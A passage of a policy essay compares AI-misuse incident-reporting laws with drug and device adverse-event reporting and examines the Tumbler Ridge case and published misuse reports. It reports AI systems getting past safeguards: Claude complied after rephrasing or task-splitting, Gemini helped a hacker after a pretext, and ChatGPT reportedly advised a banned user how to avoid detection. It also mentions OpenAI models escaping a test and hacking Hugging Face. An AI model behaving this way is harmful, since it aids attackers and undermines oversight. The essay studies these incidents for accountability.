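| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one did | has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
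| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Exempt from public records law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
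| Yearly anonymised summaries | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2029 |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) draws attention to the gap between New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day one. When the time starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. A company in California could investigate for two months and argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the investigation ended. In New York and Illinois, the time starts once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident meeting the full definition has happened. A developer therefore can't wait for certainty, but a reasonable belief that someone is misusing a model is not enough to require a report.

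The 24-hour rule applies only when one of the four kinds of critical safety incident poses the imminent risk, so it does not create a general duty to warn the police about dangerous users.

The reports can be brief. California's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report if they learn more later but, unlike drug manufacturers, don't have to. The reporting provisions of the three laws also don't require a permanent case number, which would help officials recognise when two companies have reported the same operation.

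Members of the public can report incidents too, as patients can report directly to the FDA. But companies that only host models or build products on them are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so they have no duty to report, whereas drug distributors named on the label do. This gap could become more important if customers increasingly see misuse before developers do.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois goes further than the other two states mainly by requiring independent audits. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor each year. The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor could still examine how a developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents,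 because the framework must explain that process. But the reporting provisions do not require developers to keep records of all the misuse they know about, as drug manufacturers must do for adverse events.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to record serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

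The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death can be enough, and there is no exception for crimes that a person supervises.

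A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. After becoming aware that its model was involved, a developer has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Signatories must also report if they suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model led to the harm, which brings the code close to the drug rule. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days after that. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, but Meta has declined. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act but isn't bound by the code's deadlines.

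It is unclear how well this duty fits deliberate misuse. The definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a model that writes a fraudulent email for a criminal has not malfunctioned. The words "incident" and "indirectly" are broad enough to include such a case, but a company could dispute that reading. The duty also depends on harm occurring, so a developer that stops an attack in time may have nothing to report.

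### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

American law already requires companies to report one kind of misuse, child sexual abuse material, case by case. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, an online service provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent offence involving such material must report it "as soon as reasonably possible". The report goes to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes it to the police. Realistic computer-generated images can count as such material. Both OpenAI and Anthropic send reports.

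This duty resembles drug reporting more closely than the state AI laws do. It has no minimum number of victims, the offence need only be apparent, and the provider doesn't have to establish that its product made the crime possible. Since 2024, the provider has also had to preserve the contents of a report for a year so that investigators can use them.

The law is also narrower than drug reporting because it doesn't require a provider to search for the material. The number of reports a company sends therefore depends on how carefully it looks, and a company that never looks may send none. The law's success with images may not carry over to other kinds of misuse, because an abusive image is often recognisable on its own and, as the dating apps showed, a harmful conversation may not be.

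### Four cases tested against the laws

Four kinds of misuse illustrate how much these rules differ. The first three come from developers' misuse reports. Some of these happened before the laws took effect, so the comparison treats each law as if it had been in force at the time.

Anthropic's August 2025 collection describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. His demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. If each of the 17 had paid that amount, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the state laws' $1 billion threshold. The campaign would also fail the test of human supervision, because he directed it himself. European law is more likely to require a report, because the thefts were serious cybersecurity breaches, although developers might dispute whether the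 duty covers victims outside the EU.

**Surveillance of dissidents.** In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts used to work on a tool for monitoring social media for anti-China protests in Western countries. The users claimed to send the results to Chinese security services. The state laws list what a model must do to create a catastrophic risk, and surveillance isn't on the list, so even a programme covering millions of people would probably not qualify. In Europe, the tool could breach personal data rules, which protect fundamental rights. But OpenAI could see people editing and debugging the tool's code, which doesn't show that anyone used it against a particular person.

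The request for help making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, described earlier, could have involved a far greater danger than the extortion. But none of the AI laws would have required Anthropic to report it, because the classifier blocked the request and nobody suffered harm.

**Threats of violence.** Suppose a user tells a chatbot over several days that he plans to shoot his colleagues and asks when the office is busiest, and the developer bans him. The state laws don't apply, because a planned shooting by a person is not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, however imminent it is. The European duty might apply if he killed someone and the chatbot had contributed to the attack, but a report would then be too late to prevent the attack. A developer may still choose to call the police, and many people would expect it to.

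By comparison, a rule modelled on drug law would require a developer to report a case once it could identify an account, a source for the evidence, the model involved and a suspected harm. The developer would have 15 days if the harm was serious and its published safety assessments had not described that kind of harm. It would include other cases in a quarterly report.

Such a rule would cover the extortion even if Anthropic doubted that Claude had made much difference. It wouldn't necessarily cover the blocked research or the threats. Drug law requires an adverse event, though not proof that the drug caused it, and in those two cases nobody has yet fallen ill or been shot. To include them, lawmakers would have to make a suspected attempt to cause serious harm reportable in itself.

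| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and code | US child abuse material law | Drug-style rule: harm has occurred | Drug-style rule that includes attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | No | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Surveillance of dissidents | No | Arguable | No | Only with evidence that someone used the tool | Yes |
| Blocked biological research | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the developer suspects a harmful purpose |
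| One user's threats | No | Not before someone is hurt | No | No | Yes |

The state laws require none of these reports, and a direct copy of drug law would require only one. A rule that requires reports only after an injury suits drug manufacturers, but AI developers often see people preparing to cause harm, and such a rule would leave out their most useful evidence.

### Arguments over the threshold

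California's high threshold was partly a political compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators limited some kinds of critical safety incident to cases that actually result in harm, removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups opposed it, and three others opposed it unless legislators made further changes.

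The most common argument for a high threshold is that a lower one would give officials too many trivial reports to handle. The drug database FAERS received more than 1.2 million reports in 2014. An AI developer could produce far more if it had to report every automated alert, since its classifiers examine huge numbers of conversations and many alerts are mistaken. The exception for drug studies supports this argument. When a company collects events systematically, drug law requires an expedited report only if something more than timing suggests that the drug caused the event, and a developer that screens all its traffic is in a similar position.

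Drug law also has ways to manage the volume of reports. Companies must expedite reports only for serious and unexpected events and send the rest in batches, and the four-item test excludes reports too vague to use. A misuse rule could likewise exclude alerts that no person has reviewed. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied at Anthropic would have added less than 0.1% to the FDA's intake in 2014. Those accounts were only part of the misuse at one company, but the figure suggests a duty limited to investigated cases would be manageable.

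Privacy is a harder problem, because a misuse report is about a suspect, whereas the patient in an adverse event report usually has nothing to fear from it. A mistaken report could draw police attention to a novelist researching a murder or a scientist studying a toxin. Anthropic's difficulty in telling harmful biology from medical research shows that such mistakes would be common in borderline cases. Users might also stop asking a chatbot about illness, abuse or their own violent thoughts if they thought their questions could be reported.

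Drug companies replace patients' names with codes, and a developer could do the same for users. A regulator that wants to know how often criminals use models for extortion needs a description of the method, the model and the damage, but seldom the person's name. Police trying to prevent a shooting do need a name. The law could create separate duties, requiring coded reports for most misuse and identified reports to the police only when there is an imminent threat to life. The child abuse material law shows that legislators will accept identified reports when the offence is serious and relatively easy to recognise.

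Companies also object to the cost of reviewing cases, writing reports and answering officials' questions. This objection is strong for a small developer, which must report critical safety incidents under all three state laws if its model exceeds the computing threshold. It is less persuasive for the largest companies, which already investigate misuse and publish reports on selected cases. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws.

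Supporters of broader reporting argue that governments cannot make good rules if they know much less than the companies they regulate. The Institute for Law & AI contends that mandatory reports of serious events help close this gap, particularly while people still disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Under the current state laws, officials could receive no reports for several years while misuse became much more common. An annual summary listing no incidents would then be accurate but could easily leave people too reassured.

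If a broader duty covered only what a developer happened to know, companies would have a reason to investigate less, because those that investigated thoroughly would report more cases and look worse than those that did not. Requiring written procedures and records, as drug law does, would reduce this problem because an inspector could then check whether a developer had looked for cases.

There is now some pressure to lower the threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had opposed the law. It has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed the events to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU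 AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Institute for Law & AI).

California's built-in review may not help much. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it doesn't have to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the annual reports must include any changes to the law that officials recommend, and New York's Department of Financial Services can also issue rules to carry out the state's Act.

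Congress could replace this system with a national one. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, President Trump's December 2025 order against conflicting state AI laws led several states to narrow or withdraw legislation but did not stop these three. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would turn the three states' approach into federal law. If Congress also copied the states' definition of a critical safety incident, developers across the country would still not have to report any of the four cases above.

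## Late and withheld reports

Each expedited report on a drug gives the date the manufacturer first received the information, and the FDA records when the report arrived, so researchers can check how often manufacturers miss the 15-day deadline. AI misuse has no comparable database, so outsiders know about developers' delays only from individual cases. One of the best documented involves the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

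### Late reports on drugs

*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million expedited reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014, 9.94% of them after the 15-day deadline. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, 160,383 reports were late, and 40,464 of those involved a patient's death.

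Many of these reports were months late. According to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015), companies took 16 to 90 days to send 5.2% of all the reports, 91 to 180 days to send 2.2%, and more than 180 days to send 2.5%. The slowest group contains about 40,000 reports, all of which reached the FDA at least five months late.

Companies were slower to report deaths than other events. They sent 88.3% of reports involving a death on time, compared with 90.7% of the rest, so a report of a death was about a quarter more likely to be late (11.7% against 9.3%). MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* notes that this difference remained after the researchers allowed for the patient's age, sex and weight, the number of other medicines, who had told the manufacturer, and whether the report was electronic or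 on paper.

Ma and colleagues raised an innocent explanation, that a company may spend longer checking a report of a death, for instance by asking for hospital records. A Tufts University researcher quoted by BioPharma Dive defended such care, arguing that "speed shouldn't be prioritized over accuracy". But the regulation gives companies no extra time to check deaths, and they can send what they have and add the rest later. China's rule makes these two steps explicit. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a company in China must give preliminary notice within 24 hours if its drug may have caused a death, and send the full report within 15 days.

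Checking reports also explains short delays better than long ones. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) says that companies took between 16 and 90 days to send 6.4% of reports involving a death and 5.2% of the others. They took more than 90 days to send almost 6% of reports involving a death and 4% of the others, a larger relative gap. A few deaths may take months to investigate, but the researchers saw no plausible practical reason for delays that long.

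The study can't show how many reports companies never sent. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports that it must expedite, sends 900 on time and 50 late, and discards the other 50. Researchers see 950 reports and calculate that about 5% were late, although the company broke the rule in 10% of cases. If it had also discarded the 50 late reports, researchers would have found no late reports at all.

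A company can also hide a late report by classifying the event as not serious, which moves the report into a periodic batch and out of the study, or by recording a later date of receipt. The FDA has sent companies letters complaining about both practices. Iván Marinovic, who co-wrote the study, told Andrews that its findings therefore probably underestimate the problem.

### Late reports on medical devices

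Ten years later, Alexander Everhart and colleagues did a similar study of medical devices, whose manufacturers normally have 30 days to report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results, which cover reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

| | Drugs, 2004–2014 | Devices, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 30 days |
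| Reports examined | 1.6 million | 4.4 million |
| On time | 90.1% | 71.0% |
| Late, but within 180 days | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | – | 15.5% |
| Late reports involving a death | 40,464 | 1,004 |

According to BMJ Group's announcement, manufacturers missed the deadline for more than 1.2 million reports. That total combines about 600,000 reports that were certainly late with 685,094 whose dates were missing or invalid, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late. When a manufacturer leaves out the date, no one can check whether it reported on time.

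Device makers did not show the same tendency to delay reports of deaths. About 7% of their death reports were definitely late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But MedTech Dive points out that device reports often classify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so the true percentage for deaths could be higher.

*Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) reports that three companies, Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply, sent 54.8% of the late reports. Companies often sent late reports in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports, and its manufacturer sent them all in the month it recalled the device. Until then, anyone watching the database would have seen punctual reports arriving steadily and had no reason to suspect that others were missing.

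BD told MedTech Dive that its own reports were late because, after an inspection in March 2020, it went back through two million service records from 2018 onwards and found events that it should have reported. By this account, the company had failed to recognise those events in its files, and nobody had held back a customer's complaint. If so, a company that searches its old records and reports what it finds will look worse in a study of late reports than one that doesn't search.

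The Philips case is harder to explain this way. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because the foam inside them was breaking down. An investigation by the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica, cited by MedTech Dive, found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

### Reports that companies withheld

Statistics on delay cannot prove that a company meant to hide anything. Better evidence of intent comes from guilty pleas and from documents that reached the authorities by other routes.

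SmithKline began selling Selacryn, a drug for high blood pressure, in the United States in 1979. That year it received reports of liver damage in patients, including some from France, where the drug was already on sale. It didn't pass them to the FDA as the law required, and it told doctors on the label that there was no known causal link between the drug and liver damage. SmithKline withdrew Selacryn in January 1980. By then, the drug had been linked to dozens of deaths. Federal investigators then established what the company had known, and in December 1984 it pleaded guilty to failing to report adverse reactions and to mislabelling the drug.

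Eli Lilly's arthritis drug Oraflex was on sale in Britain, under the name Opren, before the FDA approved it in April 1982. Lilly already knew that patients abroad had died after taking it, but the company had not told the FDA. The danger became public in May, when a *British Medical Journal* paper by doctors in Northern Ireland described fatal jaundice among elderly patients. Lilly withdrew the drug in August. Three years later it pleaded guilty to criminal charges that included failing to report deaths and serious illnesses.

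Bayer withheld a study rather than individual reports. Its drug Trasylol reduced bleeding during heart surgery, and in early 2006 outside researchers linked it to kidney failure, heart attacks and strokes. When the FDA's advisers met that September to consider the evidence, Bayer already had preliminary results from an analysis it had commissioned of hospital records. These results also suggested higher risks, including a higher risk of death. Bayer told neither the FDA nor the advisers, and the agency found out only when a researcher on the study alerted it. The FDA then published a warning, and Bayer called the omission a mistake. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* also describes the episode but dates it to 2005.

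The same review gives an example of findings that went undisclosed for much longer. In 1993 a manufacturer's internal report described widespread tissue scarring in mice that had received gadodiamide, a contrast agent for medical scans. Lawyers discovered the report in 2010.

Misclassifying an event can keep a warning from the regulator as effectively as concealing a study. In 2010, after inspecting Pfizer's reporting system, the FDA sent the company a warning letter objecting that it had reported serious and unexpected events late and had downgraded some to "non-serious" without a reasonable justification. Actelion, a Swiss company that sold drugs for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, received a warning letter about patients' deaths that it had not reported properly. The disease often kills, so an employee could easily blame it for a death, but that belief does not normally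 excuse the company from reporting. Companies can also describe an event misleadingly. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented incidents in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

In each of these cases, someone outside the company's control eventually learned what the company had known. Nobody can count the cases that no outsider discovered, so these examples show that manufacturers sometimes withhold reports, but not how often.

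### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, gave its version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account for human review. The reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before contacting the police.

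The shooter opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it found this account only after the police released her name. According to *Mother Jones* (2026), the company began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days after the attack. The public learned of the ban about a week later, when the *Wall Street Journal* first reported it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it.

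**How the threshold changed.** In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published a summary of its policy. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had since consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing and made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a possible risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

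OpenAI's public wording changed much less than its practice. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a post from around April 2026 in which OpenAI promised to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company had decided not to report the shooter under a standard with almost the same wording. An outsider who compared the two statements could not have guessed that OpenAI would now report the same account.

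The letter also did not promise to reopen other cases that OpenAI had decided under the old criteria. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the RCMP.

**What the lawsuits allege.** OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and did not tell the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for this in a letter to the town (Quiroz-Gutierrez, April 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). How the company reached its decision is in dispute. Mother Jones reports that staff debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders then decided that the case did not meet the threshold.

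The families of seven victims sued that month, and 30 people who were present at the shooting filed complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge of it.

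Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations played no role. No court has yet ruled on this dispute. In September OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss the cases, arguing mainly that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases concern the province's laws and institutions (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

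On 24 September, Mother Jones published the first public description of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed the reporter, Mark Follman, who had read significant portions of the chats from both of the shooter's accounts. Follman described long fantasies about mass killing, discussions of weapons and, on the day of the attack, questions about earlier school shootings. ChatGPT sometimes refused to answer. But when the shooter told it about the ban, it explained why OpenAI had flagged the first account and suggested how to avoid detection.

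If Follman's reporting is accurate, the second account contained far more evidence of danger than OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the account. The company has said that it did not know about the account until after the shooting, but an automated system may still have raised an alert that nobody connected to the banned user. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but anyone with access to the conversations could check most of what Follman wrote.

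British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies, its practices and the shooter's conversations. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and issued a formal order in September. The company then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour, so it may not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police.

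The provincial government also failed to get the shooter's chat history. When it filed its own lawsuit in September, its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share it (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The premier, David Eby, had already accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

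On 3 December, a judge in California ordered that most of the conversations be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had argued that British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American law protecting electronic communications justified secrecy. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applied to ChatGPT. Conversations about making weapons will stay sealed for now. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

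### The case against reporting more users to the police

OpenAI has serious reasons to be reluctant to call the police. O'Leary described such referrals as difficult decisions that must balance users' privacy against public safety. The company has also said that an unnecessary police visit can distress a person and their family. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police do not always respond well to reports.

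False alarms are hard to avoid when real attackers are so rare. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users. Suppose that one in ten million of them, or 80 people, is planning an attack, and that OpenAI's checks correctly identify 90% of those, or 72. If the checks also wrongly identify one in every 100,000 innocent users, that adds about 8,000 people, so fewer than one referral in 100 would concern a real attacker. The rates are invented, but any search for something so rare has the same problem.

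The argument against referring cases to the police is stronger for automated alerts than for cases that people have read and found alarming enough to debate. A mistaken police visit is also usually much less serious than a missed attack, though it can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

The police can also add information the developer lacks. In Tumbler Ridge, they had visited the shooter's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they had removed guns from the house and later returned them. OpenAI's reviewers saw only the chats. A referral would have given the police both sets of information. It is much less certain that it would have prevented the attack, because the police and health services already had many warnings about her.

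When OpenAI closed the account without telling anyone, the danger remained. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk and left the user free to go to another chatbot. This is one person's opinion of OpenAI's motives, but a ban does protect a developer's product more reliably than it protects the public.

Some Canadians want the law to settle the matter instead of each company. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned online harms law. In September, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

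### Decisions that outsiders cannot review

Pfizer's employees had to decide whether an illness was serious, and OpenAI's had to decide whether a threat was credible and imminent. At both companies, employees did not report a case to the authorities if they decided it fell short. Reporting a case could harm their employer, and outsiders would not normally learn that employees had considered it.

But a drug company has less freedom than OpenAI had. The law defines "serious", an inspector can reread the company's file and disagree, and the doctor or patient who first reported the illness can go directly to the FDA. OpenAI set its own threshold, applied it and held the only copy of the conversations. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only the people who make money from such safety systems examine them.

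Secrecy also affects which mistakes a developer has reason to avoid. An innocent user may complain publicly about being reported, but when a developer fails to report a dangerous user, usually nobody finds out, because most people who write about violence never attack anyone, and when someone does, the chats may stay private. Before Tumbler Ridge, a developer that wanted to avoid criticism therefore had a reason to report too little. It may now have a reason to report too much, which outsiders would find almost as hard to detect.

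Even releasing the shooter's conversations will not be enough to judge the original decision fairly. Everyone who reads them will know what she did, and passages that seem unmistakable now may have resembled hundreds of others that OpenAI's reviewers saw that month. A fair reviewer would need to read a sample of the other accounts OpenAI considered referring to the police, without knowing what the users went on to do, and decide which ones it should have referred. Solomon's request would reopen those cases, but OpenAI would reassess them itself.

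## What the published misuse reports contain and what they can show

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal records of misuse, so they depend mostly on the cases it chooses to publish. These can be very detailed. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes dozens of operations in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission). In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired the rocket. Within hours the engineers were asking Claude what had gone wrong, so the test had apparently failed.

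### How developers choose their cases

Anthropic's report lists ten surveillance cases and only one fraud case, but the company picked them for being notable and new, so the counts don't show that surveillance is ten times as common. The fraud case is the large network of dating apps. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned accounts behind another large scam operation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

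OpenAI explains its choices less. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains seven case studies: two on scams, one on suspicious approaches to Americans and four on influence operations. None concerns threats of violence, although the report came out about two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the most serious case then publicly known to involve ChatGPT. OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave that case out, such as the police investigation, but anyone who relied on the report for an account of serious misuse would have missed it.

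The company's later reports are narrower. The June report covers two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, covers a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute.

Google also draws on evidence from outside its own models, so its November 2025 threat tracker could describe PROMPTSTEAL, a program that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. The program got its commands from Qwen, a Chinese model, through Hugging Face. Other investigators who obtain a copy of such a program can confirm that it calls an AI model, but they have no comparable way to check what somebody typed into Gemini or Claude.

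The table compares four reports on points a sceptical reader would want to check. Indicators of compromise are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint, that others can look for in their own systems.

| | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 (the two scam cases) | OpenAI, June 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company chose the cases | Most notable and novel | Not explained | Not explained | Described as new and unusually elaborate |
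| Total amount of misuse found | No | No | No | No |
| Indicators of compromise | Many for hacking, influence operations and fraud; none for weapons, biology or distillation | Brand names and screenshots, but no list | Hashtags and screenshots, but no list | Names of the website and some channels, but no list |
| Confirmation from victims | Contacted some victims, but quotes none | An impersonated law firm had issued a warning | None | None |
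| Time from first misuse to ban | Almost never | No | No | No |
| Failures of the company's safeguards | Several, some in detail | Not discussed | Describes some harmful output, but doesn't call it a failure | Not discussed |

Limits on what the companies can count don't fully explain the missing totals. In the distillation section of its report, Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and that another, Zhipu, put 770,609 exchanges through one part of its system in ten days. For most other kinds of misuse, Anthropic doesn't even give the number of cases it investigated.

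### What the details reveal about speed, harm and safeguards

Anthropic seldom says how long a user was active before the ban, but readers can sometimes work out a minimum. The September report covers only operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards. One account belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who spread invented claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025, so the ban came at least two months after the vote.

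The French advertising agency's websites published their nearly identical articles on 11 September 2025, at least 11 weeks before the ban. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the operation "early, before it could build an authentic audience". "Early" may be fair as a description of the operation's reach, since most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little attention. But it describes the output poorly, because the network had by then published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

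The evidence of harm in these reports often comes from the people committing it. OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam in Cambodia as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Two pages later, OpenAI explains that its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those inputs suggested that the scammers were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI says it could not verify these claims. Not all of these targets were necessarily defrauded, and a scam worker who reports to a manager has a reason to exaggerate.

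The same problem affects a more prominent case. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated a Russian campaign in Latin America category five on the six-point Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that the campaign's local researchers apparently believed they were doing honest work. The operators' boasts to their superior are weak evidence of influence, much weaker than the articles they placed in real newspapers, which anyone can look up.

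Readers can check one finding in the August report in this way. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 had been published elsewhere first. The report gives the period the articles came from and links to some of the originals. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports that researchers listed by the institute denied any connection with it.

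Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about its model's failures. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to China's security services. When the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, Claude helped across many sessions without any intervention. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who got further by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. On the dating apps, some users told Claude's invented characters that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

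OpenAI's June report describes harmful output without treating it as a failure. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but OpenAI reports that users in the second campaign generated comments that amplified anti-Jewish tropes. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT wrote them. Google was more direct in November 2025, reporting that Gemini refused to help a hacker, then gave him useful information after he claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition.

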